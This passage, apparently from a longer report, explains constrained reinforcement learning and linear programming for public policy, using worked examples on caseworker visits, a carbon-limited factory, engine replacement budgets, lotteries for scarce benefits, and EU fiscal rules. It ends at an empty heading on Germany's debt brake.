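Public economics has long handled distribution in a similar way, through welfare weights. The planner maximises $\sum_g w_g u_g(\pi)$, where $w_g$ sets how much a gain to group $g$ counts. The Saez formula for income tax uses such weights in its term $G(z)$.

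A floor for low earners with a multiplier $\mu$ has the same effect at the margin as raising their weight from 1 to $1+\mu$. A maximum gap raises the weight on the poorer group to $1+\mu$ and lowers the weight on the richer one to $1-\mu$, which is negative if $\mu$ exceeds 1. In the two-option example, the planner prefers 30 and 45 to 32 and 60 only if $\mu$ is above about 1.3. High earners then have a weight below −0.3, so their gains count as losses, and few governments would openly adopt such a weight. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) similarly concludes that group fairness constraints in general imply positive weights for disadvantaged groups and negative weights for advantaged ones.

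This is a good reason to be cautious about gap limits, but weights have problems too. In the six-policy example, if high earners have a weight of 1 and low earners a weight of 2.8, the planner picks A, which gives low earners 18. At 3.0 it picks D, which gives them 25, and at 3.2 it picks F, which gives them 32. A parliament could hardly say whether it meant 2.8 or 3.2, yet low earners' income depends on the choice. With a floor of 25, it can specify the result it intends directly.

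A floor is also easier for outsiders to enforce than a weight. A court, an auditor or a journalist can compare low earners' average income with 25, and a group that falls below it has a clear complaint. Nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether officials used a weight of 2.8 or 3.0, and a family harmed by the choice would have to argue about the whole formula. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) defend judging algorithms by their results, but concede that uncertainty, subjectivity and the difficulty of combining different people's wellbeing can make this approach impractical. Nilforoshan and colleagues also acknowledge that estimating the effects of decisions and finding out what people want are hard.

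The case for a floor is weaker where the level is arbitrary. A planner with a floor of 25 has no reason to prefer 24 to 18 if it cannot reach 25, and no reason to go beyond 25 once it has. With weights, improvements count at every level. A government can combine the two. Kübler and colleagues, for example, maximised a weighted sum of all generations' welfare while requiring that no generation lose.

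## Training a policy to satisfy constraints

Limits on error rates and averages, such as the 2% limit on wrongful refusals, apply to the policy as a whole, so the optimiser has to account for them while it searches for the policy.

### An exact method for small problems

If a problem has few states and the programmer knows how each action changes the state, the programmer can add these limits to the linear program mentioned earlier. Its unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state.

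Suppose a city supports 1,000 households. Each month, 10% of the stable households fall behind with the rent. A household in arrears recovers within the month with a probability of 60% if a caseworker visits and 20% otherwise. The city can afford 100 visits a month and wants as many stable households as possible. Let $S$ be the number of stable households, $V$ the number in arrears that get a visit, and $W$ the number in arrears that don't. In the long run, as many households recover each month as fall into arrears, so

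$$S+V+W=1000,\qquad 0.1\,S=0.6\,V+0.2\,W,\qquad V\le 100$$

The largest possible $S$ is 800, with $V=100$ and $W=100$, so the city should visit half of the households in arrears. The program gets the right answer because its second equation includes the effect of visits on the number of households in arrears. A planner who ignored this effect would assume that 333 households were in arrears, as there would be without visits, and would expect 100 visits to reach only 30% of them.

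The general version, which Rawat traces to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, uses discounted shares. Let $x(s,a)$ be the share of time the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with early steps counting for more. The program is

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,d$$

$$\text{and}\quad \sum_{a}x(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'$$

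Here $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in state $s'$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. The last line serves the same purpose as the second equation for the city. Once the program is solved, the policy's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the share $x(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $x(s,\cdot)$ over all actions in that state.

A limit on a rate also fits, although a rate is a ratio. If $p(s)$ is the probability that a claimant in state $s$ is entitled to the benefit, the 2% limit on wrongful refusals becomes

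$$\sum_s p(s)\,x(s,\text{refuse})\le 0.02\sum_s x(s,\text{refuse})$$

which is linear in the unknowns. The agency still needs an estimate of $p(s)$, and the limit is only as reliable as that estimate.

### Several rules in one program

The Lyft framework that Ramachandiran and colleagues published in October 2026 puts six kinds of business rule into one linear program. Four of them resemble rules that governments set.

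| Rule | Line in the program | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | $x(s,a)=0$ for each excluded pair | Customers in state $s$ never get offer $a$ |
| Exposure | $\sum_s x(s,a)\le E_a$ | With $E_a=0.05$, offer $a$ goes out in at most 5% of interactions |
| Fairness | $\sum_{s\in g}x(s,a)\ge F_{g,a}$ | Group $g$ gets at least a minimum amount of offer $a$ |
| Budget | $\sum_{s,a}\omega(a)\,x(s,a)\le B$ | Average spending stays within $B$, where $\omega(a)$ is the cost of $a$ |

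The fairness minimum is a share of all interactions. If a group accounts for 10% of interactions and its minimum is 0.02, at least one in five of its interactions must include the offer. If the group shrinks to 5%, the same minimum requires two in five. A government that wants a fixed rate within each group can write the rule as a ratio, like the limit on refusals.

Ramachandiran and colleagues tested the method on 68 weeks of Lyft data about ride discounts. They sorted riders into eight states by how recently and how often they had travelled and how much they had spent. Each week Lyft could offer a rider a coupon or do nothing, so the program had only 16 unknowns, one for each combination of state and action. Because Lyft had not handed out past coupons at random, they gave more weight to riders whose treatment had been unlikely given their history. This correction works only if the data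 include everything that influenced both the coupons and the riders' behaviour.

The optimised policy gave out the same share of coupons as before, but gave fewer to the best customers and more to new riders and lapsed high spenders. It raised the estimated long-term value of customers by 19% over the company's past policy, and by 8% over a policy that considered only the current week. These estimates come from a model fitted to the last 16 weeks of data, and the company has not tested the policy on live customers. The reported comparisons limit only the number of coupons, so they don't measure how much a fairness minimum would lower customer value.

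Linear programs become impractical as the number of facts about each case grows. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million states, and the program needs a variable for every action in each state. It also needs transition probabilities, which an agency may not know. The alternative is to learn the policy by trial and error and enforce the limits through penalties.

### The Lagrangian method

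The Lagrangian method charges the learner a price, the multiplier $\lambda$, for each unit of cost and adjusts the price until the policy meets the limit. It repeats four steps:

1. Fix $\lambda$.
2. Improve the policy, using reward minus $\lambda$ times cost as the score.
3. Run the policy and measure its average cost, $\hat J_C$.
4. Raise $\lambda$ if the cost is above the limit $d$, and lower it if the cost is below.

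The update in the last step is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

In the city example, visiting every household in arrears takes 143 visits a month and keeps 857 households stable, compared with 667 with no visits. Suppose the city starts with $\lambda=1$ and uses $\eta=0.01$.

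In the first round, always visiting scores 857 − 143 = 714, which is more than the 667 for never visiting. The learner makes 143 visits, 43 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.43 to 1.43. In the second round, always visiting scores 857 − 1.43 × 143 = 653, which is less than 667, so the learner makes no visits. That is 100 below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 1 to 0.43.

The Lagrange multiplier never settles, because the right policy is to visit half of the households in arrears, and a learner that picks the best policy for each multiplier value chooses to visit all of them or none, except at 1.33, where every visiting rate scores the same. Over many rounds, this learner visits all of them 70% of the time and none 30% of the time. This averages 100 visits and 800 stable households, exactly the linear program's answer, although neither policy is the right one.

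In practice, the learner is usually a neural network that changes its policy a little each round, so the swings are less abrupt. Rawat describes PPO-Lagrangian as the dominant version. It combines the multiplier with PPO, a learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. It also estimates future rewards and future costs separately.

### A factory with a carbon limit

Rawat compared the Lagrangian method with the exact answer in a simulated factory. The factory holds up to eight units in stock and faces demand that switches between low and high, which gives 18 states. In each period it makes up to three units using dirty or clean energy, so it has eight possible actions. Each unit sells for 10. A unit made with dirty energy costs 2 and emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide, while a unit made with clean energy costs 5 and emits half a ton. The limit on total discounted emissions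 is 31.35, or 30% of what the most profitable unconstrained policy would emit.

| Method | Return | Emissions | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program (exact optimum) | 186.4 | 31.35 | 1.20 |
| Learning without the limit | 257.8 | 99.08 | None |
| Lagrangian learning | 178.4 | 28.44 | 1.40 |

The factory's costs determine the exact multiplier. Clean energy costs 3 more per unit and saves 2.5 tons of carbon, so each ton saved costs 1.20. At that carbon price, either kind of energy costs 5.60 per unit in total. The factory prefers dirty energy below that price and clean energy above it.

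The Lagrangian learner's multiplier rose from zero and settled about 17% above the exact value, with almost no overshoot. Its return was 4% below the optimum. Part of that gap is a measurement effect, because Rawat stopped the learner's test runs after 100 steps, which removes 1–2% of the return.

The emissions figure is an average over ten training runs, with a standard error of 3.60, so the standard deviation across the trained policies is about 11. The average is only 3 below the limit, so some of the ten policies probably exceeded it. A government that trains and uses a single policy would have to test that policy separately, however well the method does on average.

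### Oscillation and feedback control

The factory's multiplier rose smoothly, but in harder problems the multiplier often swings up and down, and the costs swing with it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained that this happens because the standard update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. After a period of overspending the sum is large, so the multiplier stays high until enough underspending has brought the sum back down.

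Their remedy was the PID controller, a device that engineers have long used to keep temperatures and speeds at a target. It sets the price from three quantities:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current violation, $I$ is the sum of past and current violations (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are their respective weights.

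Suppose the city makes 140, 120 and then 100 visits in successive rounds, with a limit of 100. The running total of violations is 40, 60 and 60. With $K_I=0.01$ and the other constants at zero, the penalty per visit is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. It is still at its highest when the violation has ended, so visits will keep falling, now below the limit. Adding $K_P=0.01$ changes the penalties to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, so the penalty is high from the first round and falls when visits reach the limit.

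Stooke and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The current-violation term removed most of the oscillation. Adjusting the ordinary multiplier faster also removed it, but made the multiplier jump so wildly that the robots earned less reward. They also found that learning depended on the units of the reward. If a tax office switches from counting revenue in thousands of dollars to single dollars, the right multiplier becomes 1,000 times as large, and a starting value or step size that worked before may fail. Rescaling the reward and constraint terms to similar sizes largely solved this in their experiments.

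A multiplier that rises too far may also take a long time to come down. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for limits on probabilities. Suppose an agency must decide 99.9% of claims on time. Ten rounds in which it decides only 90% on time add 0.99 to the sum of violations. Perfect performance beats the target by only 0.001 per round, so it takes 990 perfect rounds to cancel the ten bad ones, and meanwhile the policy is far too cautious. Peng and colleagues stop adding to the sum, or add to it more slowly, while violations are large.

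*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a controller that estimates the disturbances pushing costs away from the limit and compensates for them. The standard multiplier and the PID version are special cases of its formula. In simulations, it reduced oscillation further.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier method that tries to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. At each update, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. The new policy must also be close to the old one, because the estimates come from data gathered under the old policy. The algorithm calculates the multiplier from scratch at every update, so it doesn't carry over an outdated value.

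Achiam and colleagues proved that the expected cost after an update is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest permitted change in the policy and $\epsilon$ measures how much the new choice of actions can change expected cost in any one state. This bound can be loose. With $\gamma=0.95$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the second term is 5.4. If the limit is 5, the theorem guarantees only that expected cost stays below 10.4.

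The guarantee also assumes an exact solution to each update, which is impractical for a large neural network. The working algorithm uses approximations and sampled data, so it can produce a policy that breaks the limit. If it can't find an update that complies, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. Achiam and colleagues recommend adding a safety margin to the costs.

In the original experiments with simulated robots, Constrained Policy Optimization kept costs close to the limit, while a Lagrangian learner often overshot or overcorrected. Later comparisons were less favourable. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better. On one task in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, Constrained Policy Optimization had a low mean cost but very high costs in some runs, and it earned about a ninth of the reward of the best methods.

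### Recent improvements

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) speeds up the return to compliance after a violation by adding a correction that depends on how strongly the constrained quantity responds to changes in the policy. If a policy is 10 over its limit and each unit of adjustment reduces that quantity by 5, it needs an adjustment of 2. If each unit reduces it by only 0.5, the policy needs an adjustment of 20. An ordinary multiplier does not adjust for this difference, so it can overshoot in the first case and respond too slowly in the second.

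Belouadah and colleagues compared their method with 11 others on nine simulated robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. Their method's average cost was within the limit on all nine. On the four navigation tasks, Constrained Policy Optimization's average cost was between 25.0 and 33.3. On most tasks, the new method had the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limit, but on one running task a 2020 method also stayed within it and its reward was over 40% higher. The researchers set the strength of the new method's correction differently for running and navigation.

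A learner can also break a limit because it underestimates future costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) corrects for this by adding a cost based on stored past experience, and reports far fewer violations. Adding a constant to the cost estimates was less reliable. In one comparison, adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3.

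Other work addresses the problem in the city example, where the averages were right but every individual policy was wrong. Most proofs for multiplier methods apply to a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from training at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the chosen policy may break the limit badly. In the example, the city would have a 70% chance of picking the policy that visits everyone, which would exceed the budget by 43% every month. Developers usually deploy the final policy from training instead, which the proofs don't cover.

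The augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. Suppose the city starts again at $\lambda=1$ and adds a penalty of 0.005 times the square of the gap between visits and the limit. The best policy now makes 133 visits, because the extra penalty makes further visits not worthwhile. The excess of 33 raises $\lambda$ to 1.33, at which the best policy makes exactly 100 visits. Lu and colleagues proved that the final policy from their version comes close to the best compliant policy in problems with a limited number of states, and for one simple class of larger policies. On simulated robots, it performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization.

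In October 2026, the same group proposed a faster method in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The method gives the learner a small bonus for randomness. Each price then has a single best policy, which changes smoothly as the price changes, so the city's visiting rate could settle near one half. Halving the remaining error takes about 11 times as many policy updates, compared with 64 times for the augmented method. The bonus favours policies that decide cases partly by lottery, which a government may find hard to defend, as the next section explains.

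### Compliance during training

A learner that adjusts a multiplier will usually break the limit many times before it finds a good policy. This does no harm in a simulator, but if an agency lets the policy keep learning on real cases, every violation affects people or money.

Some methods guarantee limits on expected cost during learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with high probability that every policy it tries has an expected cost within the limit, though a single run can still exceed that limit. Policies are usually frozen before use, which avoids violations from learning in the real world as long as any retraining also takes place in the simulator.

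### Compliance in every run

These methods all normally limit average cost. Peng and colleagues estimate that such a constraint leaves roughly a 50% chance of a violation in any one run. The exact chance depends on how costs vary, but it is about half if the policy's average cost equals the limit and each run is equally likely to be above or below that limit.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) argues that an average is the correct target when violations can offset one another, as with a long-run power budget, but not when good conduct in one case can't undo harm in another. A treasury that is allowed to borrow can repay this year's overspending next year, but an agency that wrongfully evicts one family can't make up for it by treating the next family correctly.

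Stricter training sometimes keeps the worst runs within budget. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint on a navigation task, including a multiplier that responded to high costs in the ten most recent runs and a version that included the remaining budget in the state. As they tightened the constraints, the reward fell towards zero, yet the worst tenth of runs still had costs over five times the limit. On two running tasks, training to a lower limit than the real one brought the worst tenth within budget, and the robots still ran well.

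They suggest that the difference depends on how often a run can succeed while staying within its limits. For a relief fund, this would depend on whether it can help people in a flood year without overspending. If it can't, training with a tighter spending limit will mostly teach the policy to withhold help. An agency can check this by looking at the worst simulated years as well as the average.

### Compliance outside the simulator

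The Lucas critique is one reason why real costs can exceed simulated ones. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, proved a bound on the difference:

$$\text{real cost}\;\le\;\text{simulated cost}+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where $D$ is the average mismatch between the simulator's next state and the real one, and $L$ measures how strongly later costs depend on the state. With $\gamma=0.95$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 19. If the mismatch at a typical step changes later costs by 0.1 million, the real total could exceed the simulated one by 1.9 million.

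A common precaution is to train the policy in many versions of the simulator, but an average over versions can hide a violation. If a policy costs 15 million in half of the simulated economies and 33 million in the other half, it averages 24 million and meets a limit of 25 million. A country that resembles the second half will overspend by 8 million. To prevent this, As and colleagues add a penalty wherever the versions disagree about what will happen next, which steers the policy towards actions with predictable results. On two real robots, policies trained this way met their limits without further learning.

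A stricter approach requires a policy to meet the limit in the worst of a set of possible economies, where multipliers are less reliable. In an ordinary CMDP, the right multiplier leads to the best compliant policy if some policy meets the limits with room to spare. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) points out that this property, called strong duality, fails in the worst-case problem, and proposes an algorithm that doesn't use multipliers. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) also avoids relying on strong duality.

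Like the worst-case budget described earlier, both approaches cover only the possibilities that the designer includes. If no version of a tax simulator lets people hide income, all of them will overestimate revenue in the same way, and penalizing disagreement between them will not correct the error.

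## What happens when a constraint binds or cannot be met

A method that uses multipliers produces a policy and one multiplier for each limit. The multipliers show which limits restrict the policy, and how strongly. If the limits contradict one another, no choice of multipliers can satisfy them all, and somebody has to decide which limit to relax.

### Slack and binding limits

In a standard CMDP, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

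$$\lambda_i\,\big(d_i-J_{C_i}(\pi^*)\big)=0\quad\text{for every limit } i$$

where $J_{C_i}(\pi^*)$ is the policy's average cost of type $i$. Mathematicians call this complementary slackness. One of the two factors has to be zero, so a limit with room to spare has a multiplier of zero, and a limit with a positive multiplier has nothing to spare.

In the example of the city that visits households in arrears, the limit of 100 visits a month binds. One more visit a month would keep another 1.33 households stable, so the multiplier is 1.33. If the city could afford 200 visits, it would need only 143 to reach every household in arrears, so the limit would not bind and the multiplier would be zero.

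### What a government can read from the price

The city can plan with the shadow price, which is the number of additional households that one more visit keeps stable. If a visit costs \$150, the city pays about \$113 a month for each additional stable household. If a second district had a shadow price of 0.9, moving ten visits from there to the first district would keep about four more households stable overall.

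However, a constraint's multiplier applies only to small changes. Ramachandiran and colleagues describe the multiplier on Lyft's coupon budget as the return on the next dollar. When they solved their optimization problem for a range of budgets, each increase added less customer value than the one before, so the multiplier at today's budget would overstate the gain from doubling the budget.

The price also depends on the objective. In the factory example, the price of 1.20 per ton of carbon is the profit the factory gives up, and it doesn't measure the harm a ton of carbon does. Likewise, the price of a fairness minimum at Lyft is the customer value the company gives up. A high price is a reason to re-examine a guardrail, but it can't show that the guardrail does more harm than good, because the objective leaves out the benefits of fairness.

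Limits can also interact. Suppose the city has enough caseworkers and cars for exactly 100 visits. Adding only a caseworker or only a car would not allow any more visits. A linear program may still give caseworkers a shadow price of 1.33 and cars a shadow price of zero, or the reverse, because only the sum of the two matters. Before acting on a shadow price, an agency should relax the limit in the program and solve it again.

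A constraint can still be necessary when its shadow price is zero. For example, a benefit floor may cost nothing in a boom, when everyone's income is above it, but a great deal in a recession.

### An engine with a replacement budget

Rawat works through a small example based on a well-known model of bus maintenance. An engine is either good or worn. A good engine earns 1 per period and, if the manager keeps it, has a 50% chance of wearing out. A worn engine earns 0.2 and stays worn. Replacing an engine costs 0.5, and the next period starts with a good one. The first engine is good, and the discount factor is 0.9.

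Without a limit, the manager should replace every worn engine. Suppose replacements may make up at most 20% of all decisions, with early decisions weighted more heavily.

| Rule for a worn engine | Replacements as a share of decisions | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Never replace | 0 | 3.4545 |
| Replace with a probability of 0.4074 | 0.2 | 4.6727 |
| Always replace | 0.3103 | 5.3448 |

A fixed rule takes the same action whenever the engine is in the same condition. The only fixed rule that stays within the budget is never to replace the engine. Always replacing worn engines exceeds it, and a rule that replaces good engines would need a replacement in every period.

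The numbers follow from two equations. Let $x$ be the share of decisions that are replacements of worn engines, and $L$ the share of time that the engine is good. Then

$$L=0.1+0.9\,(0.5\,L+x)$$

The 0.1 is the weight of the first period, when the engine is good. The rest is the discounted chance of entering a period with a good engine, either because it didn't wear out or because the manager replaced it. The return is

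$$10\,\big[L+0.2\,(1-L-x)-0.5\,x\big]=3.4545+6.0909\,x$$

With $x=0.2$, the engine is good 0.509 of the time and worn 0.491 of the time. Replacing it in 0.2 of all periods therefore means replacing a worn engine with probability 0.2/0.491, or 0.4074.

The slope, 6.0909, is the multiplier. If the budget rises from 0.20 to 0.21, the return rises by about 0.061. Extending the same slope to a budget of 0.5 would predict a return of 6.5, but the return stops rising at 5.3448 because there are no more worn engines to replace beyond a budget of 0.3103. The multiplier has no single value at exactly 0.3103, because a slightly smaller budget would lower the return at a rate of 6.0909, while a larger one would add nothing.

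The multiplier is also only as accurate as the model used to compute it. If a replacement costs 0.8 rather than the assumed 0.5, the multiplier is 3.09, about half the original figure.

### Why the best policy is a lottery

The linear program for the engine has four unknowns, one for each combination of condition and action. If a linear program has a best solution, it has at least one best solution with no more positive unknowns than equations.

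Without the budget, there is one equation for each state, so two unknowns are positive and each state has a single action. A binding budget adds a third equation, which allows a third positive unknown, so one of the states can have two actions. The policy then has to choose between them at random. At a price of 6.0909, replacing a worn engine and keeping it are equally good, so mixing the two loses nothing.

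The same count also bounds how much a policy needs to randomize. With 1,000 kinds of case and two binding limits, the program has a best solution in which at most two kinds of case face a lottery. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026), a study of sensors that share a transmission budget, proves a related result for long-run averages. If $r$ independent limits bind, a mixture of at most $r+1$ fixed rules is enough, and one random draw at the start can select the rule to follow.

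In the engine example, the manager could draw once, with a 64% chance of always replacing worn engines and a 36% chance of never replacing them. This has the same expected return and uses the same budget as drawing separately for each worn engine.

The best probability of replacing a worn engine also depends on the fleet's initial condition. If half of the engines are worn at the start, it falls from 0.4074 to 0.3437. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) notes that a constrained problem generally has no policy that is best for every starting point, whereas an unconstrained one does. A worn engine's chance of being replaced therefore depends on the condition of all the other engines.

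### Lotteries for people

People may object when a policy gives a visit to some households in arrears and nothing to others with identical files, though nobody minds if it treats two identical engines differently.

The moral case for a lottery is that it respects equal claims when there isn't enough for everyone. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that when several people have equally strong claims to something that cannot be divided, giving each an equal chance comes closest to satisfying them all. A draw also leaves no room for bribery or favouritism. Governments already use lotteries on these grounds, as in Oregon's Medicaid lottery and admissions to many oversubscribed public schools in the United States. In *United States v. Holmes*, an 1842 case about sailors who threw passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat, the court said that drawing lots would have been the fairest way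 to choose.

The objections to a lottery are strongest where a decision should depend on reasons. Public authorities often have to explain their decisions, and telling someone they lost a draw gives them nothing to dispute. EU law forbids treating comparable situations differently without an objective justification, so an agency would have to justify both the scarcity and the use of a draw. If a statute entitles everyone in arrears to a visit, refusing half of them by lottery is unlawful. Leaving punishment to chance is even harder to defend. In 1982, a New York judge let a coin toss decide whether a pickpocket would spend 20 or 30 days in jail, and the state's judicial conduct commission treated this as misconduct.

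A lottery is therefore easiest to defend for a scarce benefit that the law leaves to an agency's discretion. It is somewhat harder to defend for tax audits because they are a burden, but random selection makes audits harder to predict and evade, and it supplies the unbiased data that Black and colleagues used.

Fairness also depends on how often the city draws. If it draws again each month with a 41% chance of a visit, a household that stays in arrears for three months has a 79% chance of at least one visit. With a single draw at the start, 36% of households would never get a visit, however long they stayed in arrears. The two designs can have the same average results for the objective and the budget, so optimising for those averages does not favour the fairer design.

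### What it costs to forbid lotteries

Restricting the engine's manager to fixed rules lowers the return from 4.6727 to 3.4545, a loss of 26%. But most of this loss occurs because the rule may depend only on the engine's condition.

The manager could instead replace every worn engine during the first ten periods and then stop. This rule involves no chance. It uses 0.194 of the budget of 0.2 and earns 4.637, less than 1% below the lottery. But engines that wear out after the tenth period are not replaced. Benefit funds that run out of money before the end of the year similarly turn away late applicants, who are not necessarily the people who need help least.

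Using another fact about the case is often better than choosing at random. Two households may be identical in an eight-state model even though one has been in arrears for six months and the other for one. If the city visits the households with the longest arrears first, it has to choose at random only to break ties, and it may help more people because it uses better information. The legislature or agency still has to decide whether the extra fact is a fair reason to treat households differently.

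Forbidding lotteries also makes the computation harder, because it adds a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state. The resulting program can take far longer to solve than an ordinary linear program.

### When no policy meets every limit

Some sets of limits can be met in a normal year but not in a bad one. Suppose a government must balance its budget, pay 20 people without other income at least 30 each, and tax incomes at no more than 25%. It also spends 500 on services, so it needs 1,100. If incomes add up to 4,400, a tax of 25% raises exactly 1,100. In a recession incomes fall to 4,000, the tax raises 1,000, and the government is 100 short. No tax rate and benefit can then meet all three requirements unless the government cuts services.

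When no policy can meet every constraint, a learner with multipliers does not report the conflict. Some violation remains in every round, so at least one multiplier keeps rising. If the problem is written as a linear program, a solver will detect the conflict, and many solvers can list a small set of limits that cannot all be met together.

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies two causes of infeasibility: imperfect training and badly designed constraints. In its emergency braking example, the constraint looks only one step ahead, so the policy complies at first but the car still ends up in the forbidden area. More training may solve the first problem, but someone has to change a badly designed constraint, such as a debt limit that lets a government borrow to the ceiling in good years and leaves no room to borrow in a recession.

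### A fixed order of priority

The simplest way to settle a conflict is to rank the requirements in advance. In the recession example, the lowest-ranked requirement gives way.

| Order, from highest to lowest priority | Result |
|---|---|
| Benefit floor, tax ceiling, balanced budget | The government borrows 100 |
| Benefit floor, balanced budget, tax ceiling | The tax rate rises to 27.5%, if incomes don't respond |
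| Tax ceiling, balanced budget, benefit floor | The benefit falls from 30 to 25 |

*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) builds such an order into an optimiser. The program generates many random plans and discards those that break the most important constraint, then those that break the second, and so on. If a constraint would eliminate every remaining plan, the program keeps them all and favours those that break it least. It then generates new plans similar to the best ones and repeats the process.

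They tested it on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal, stay in a lane and avoid a forbidden zone that lay across the lane. With reaching the goal ranked first, the vehicle arrived in all 40 runs and broke only the lower-ranked of the other two rules. When those two rules had equal weight, the vehicle also reached the goal every time, but it broke the higher-ranked rule in 31 runs. Weighting the rules 25 to 1 worked as well as the fixed order, but the researchers had to set the weights separately and swap them when the order changed.

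Another method in the comparison searched for plans that met every constraint before it took the goal into account. It broke neither rule but never reached the goal, because standing still satisfied both rules. The new method could also stall when Roldan Sanchez and colleagues ranked the goal last. An agency that ranks every limit above paying benefits faces the same problem, since it can meet a spending cap by paying nobody.

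A ranking can also be too strict. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a lexicographic objective, in which the smallest improvement in the first priority outweighs any loss in the second. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses this kind of order to put reducing expected rule violations ahead of reward. If a government's first priority were to minimize the deficit, a learner with this kind of objective would cut every benefit to zero to save a little more. A government that wants a deficit of at most 3% should therefore set that figure as a limit, which stops affecting the choice of policy once it is met.

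### Violations at a stated price

A strict ranking puts the whole shortfall on one requirement. The government may prefer to split it, for example by borrowing part of the missing 100 and cutting benefits by the rest. To do this, it has to decide how much weight to give each kind of violation.

*Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) applies this idea to limits on forecasting errors. It relaxes each limit until the gain from relaxing it slightly further equals the added penalty. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro use the same principle for learned policies in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, searching for the policy and its limits together.

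Suppose borrowing $b$ costs society $0.01b^2$ and cutting benefits by a total of $c$ costs $0.03c^2$. The two must add up to 100. The total cost is lowest when the last unit of each is equally harmful:

$$0.02\,b=0.06\,c$$

The government then borrows 75 and cuts benefits by 25, from 30 to 28.75 per person. The squared terms penalize large violations disproportionately, so the government combines borrowing with benefit cuts instead of relying on one alone. But the split depends on the weights 0.01 and 0.03, and the 20 people who each lose 1.25 may ask who chose those weights.

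### Fallback policies and human decisions

A fallback is a policy that takes over when no compliant action exists. An example from training is the step in Achiam and colleagues' algorithm that reduces constraint violation. Their experiments had a single constraint, so they needed no rule for which constraint to restore first.

Governments have fallbacks as well. If Germany's parliament has not passed a budget by the start of the year, the constitution lets the government keep paying for existing institutions and legal obligations. In the United States, many federal activities have to stop when their funding lapses, as they did for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. Both fallbacks limit what the government can spend without legislative approval, but the American one leaves workers unpaid and gives an advantage in negotiations to whoever can tolerate a shutdown. Because a fallback has effects of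 its own, it should also comply with the most important requirements.

The last option is to return the decision to people. This suits conflicts between laws of equal rank, where a programmer has no authority to choose. The system should report which limits conflict, the size of the gap and the effect of each way to close it, as in the table above. Parliament needs time to decide, so the agency still needs a fallback for payments due before then.

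### The European Union's fiscal rules

Fiscal rules are the best evidence on what governments do when limits bind. The EU treaties limit a country's annual deficit to 3% of GDP and set a reference value of 60% for its debt. The rules left too little room for a downturn when they were first seriously tested. In 2003, France and Germany both exceeded the deficit limit, and the EU's finance ministers suspended the excessive deficit procedure against them.

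The EU later added a general escape clause for severe downturns. It applied from March 2020 to the end of 2023, through the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed. Since 2024, the rules have relied mainly on a multi-year path for each country's net spending. A separate national clause allows a single country to leave its path because of exceptional circumstances outside its control.

In 2025, the European Commission invited governments to use the national clause for defence. It covers increases in defence spending since 2021, up to 1.5% of GDP a year for four years, or 6% of GDP in total. The Council of the EU activated it for 15 countries in July 2025, and for Germany later that year.

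This is a permitted violation with a purpose, a maximum and an end date. It partly resembles a priority order, since defence comes before the spending path. The clause provides no money, so the extra 60 becomes debt unless the country raises taxes or cuts other spending. When the clause expires, the higher defence budget has to fit within the ordinary path.

### Germany's debt brake

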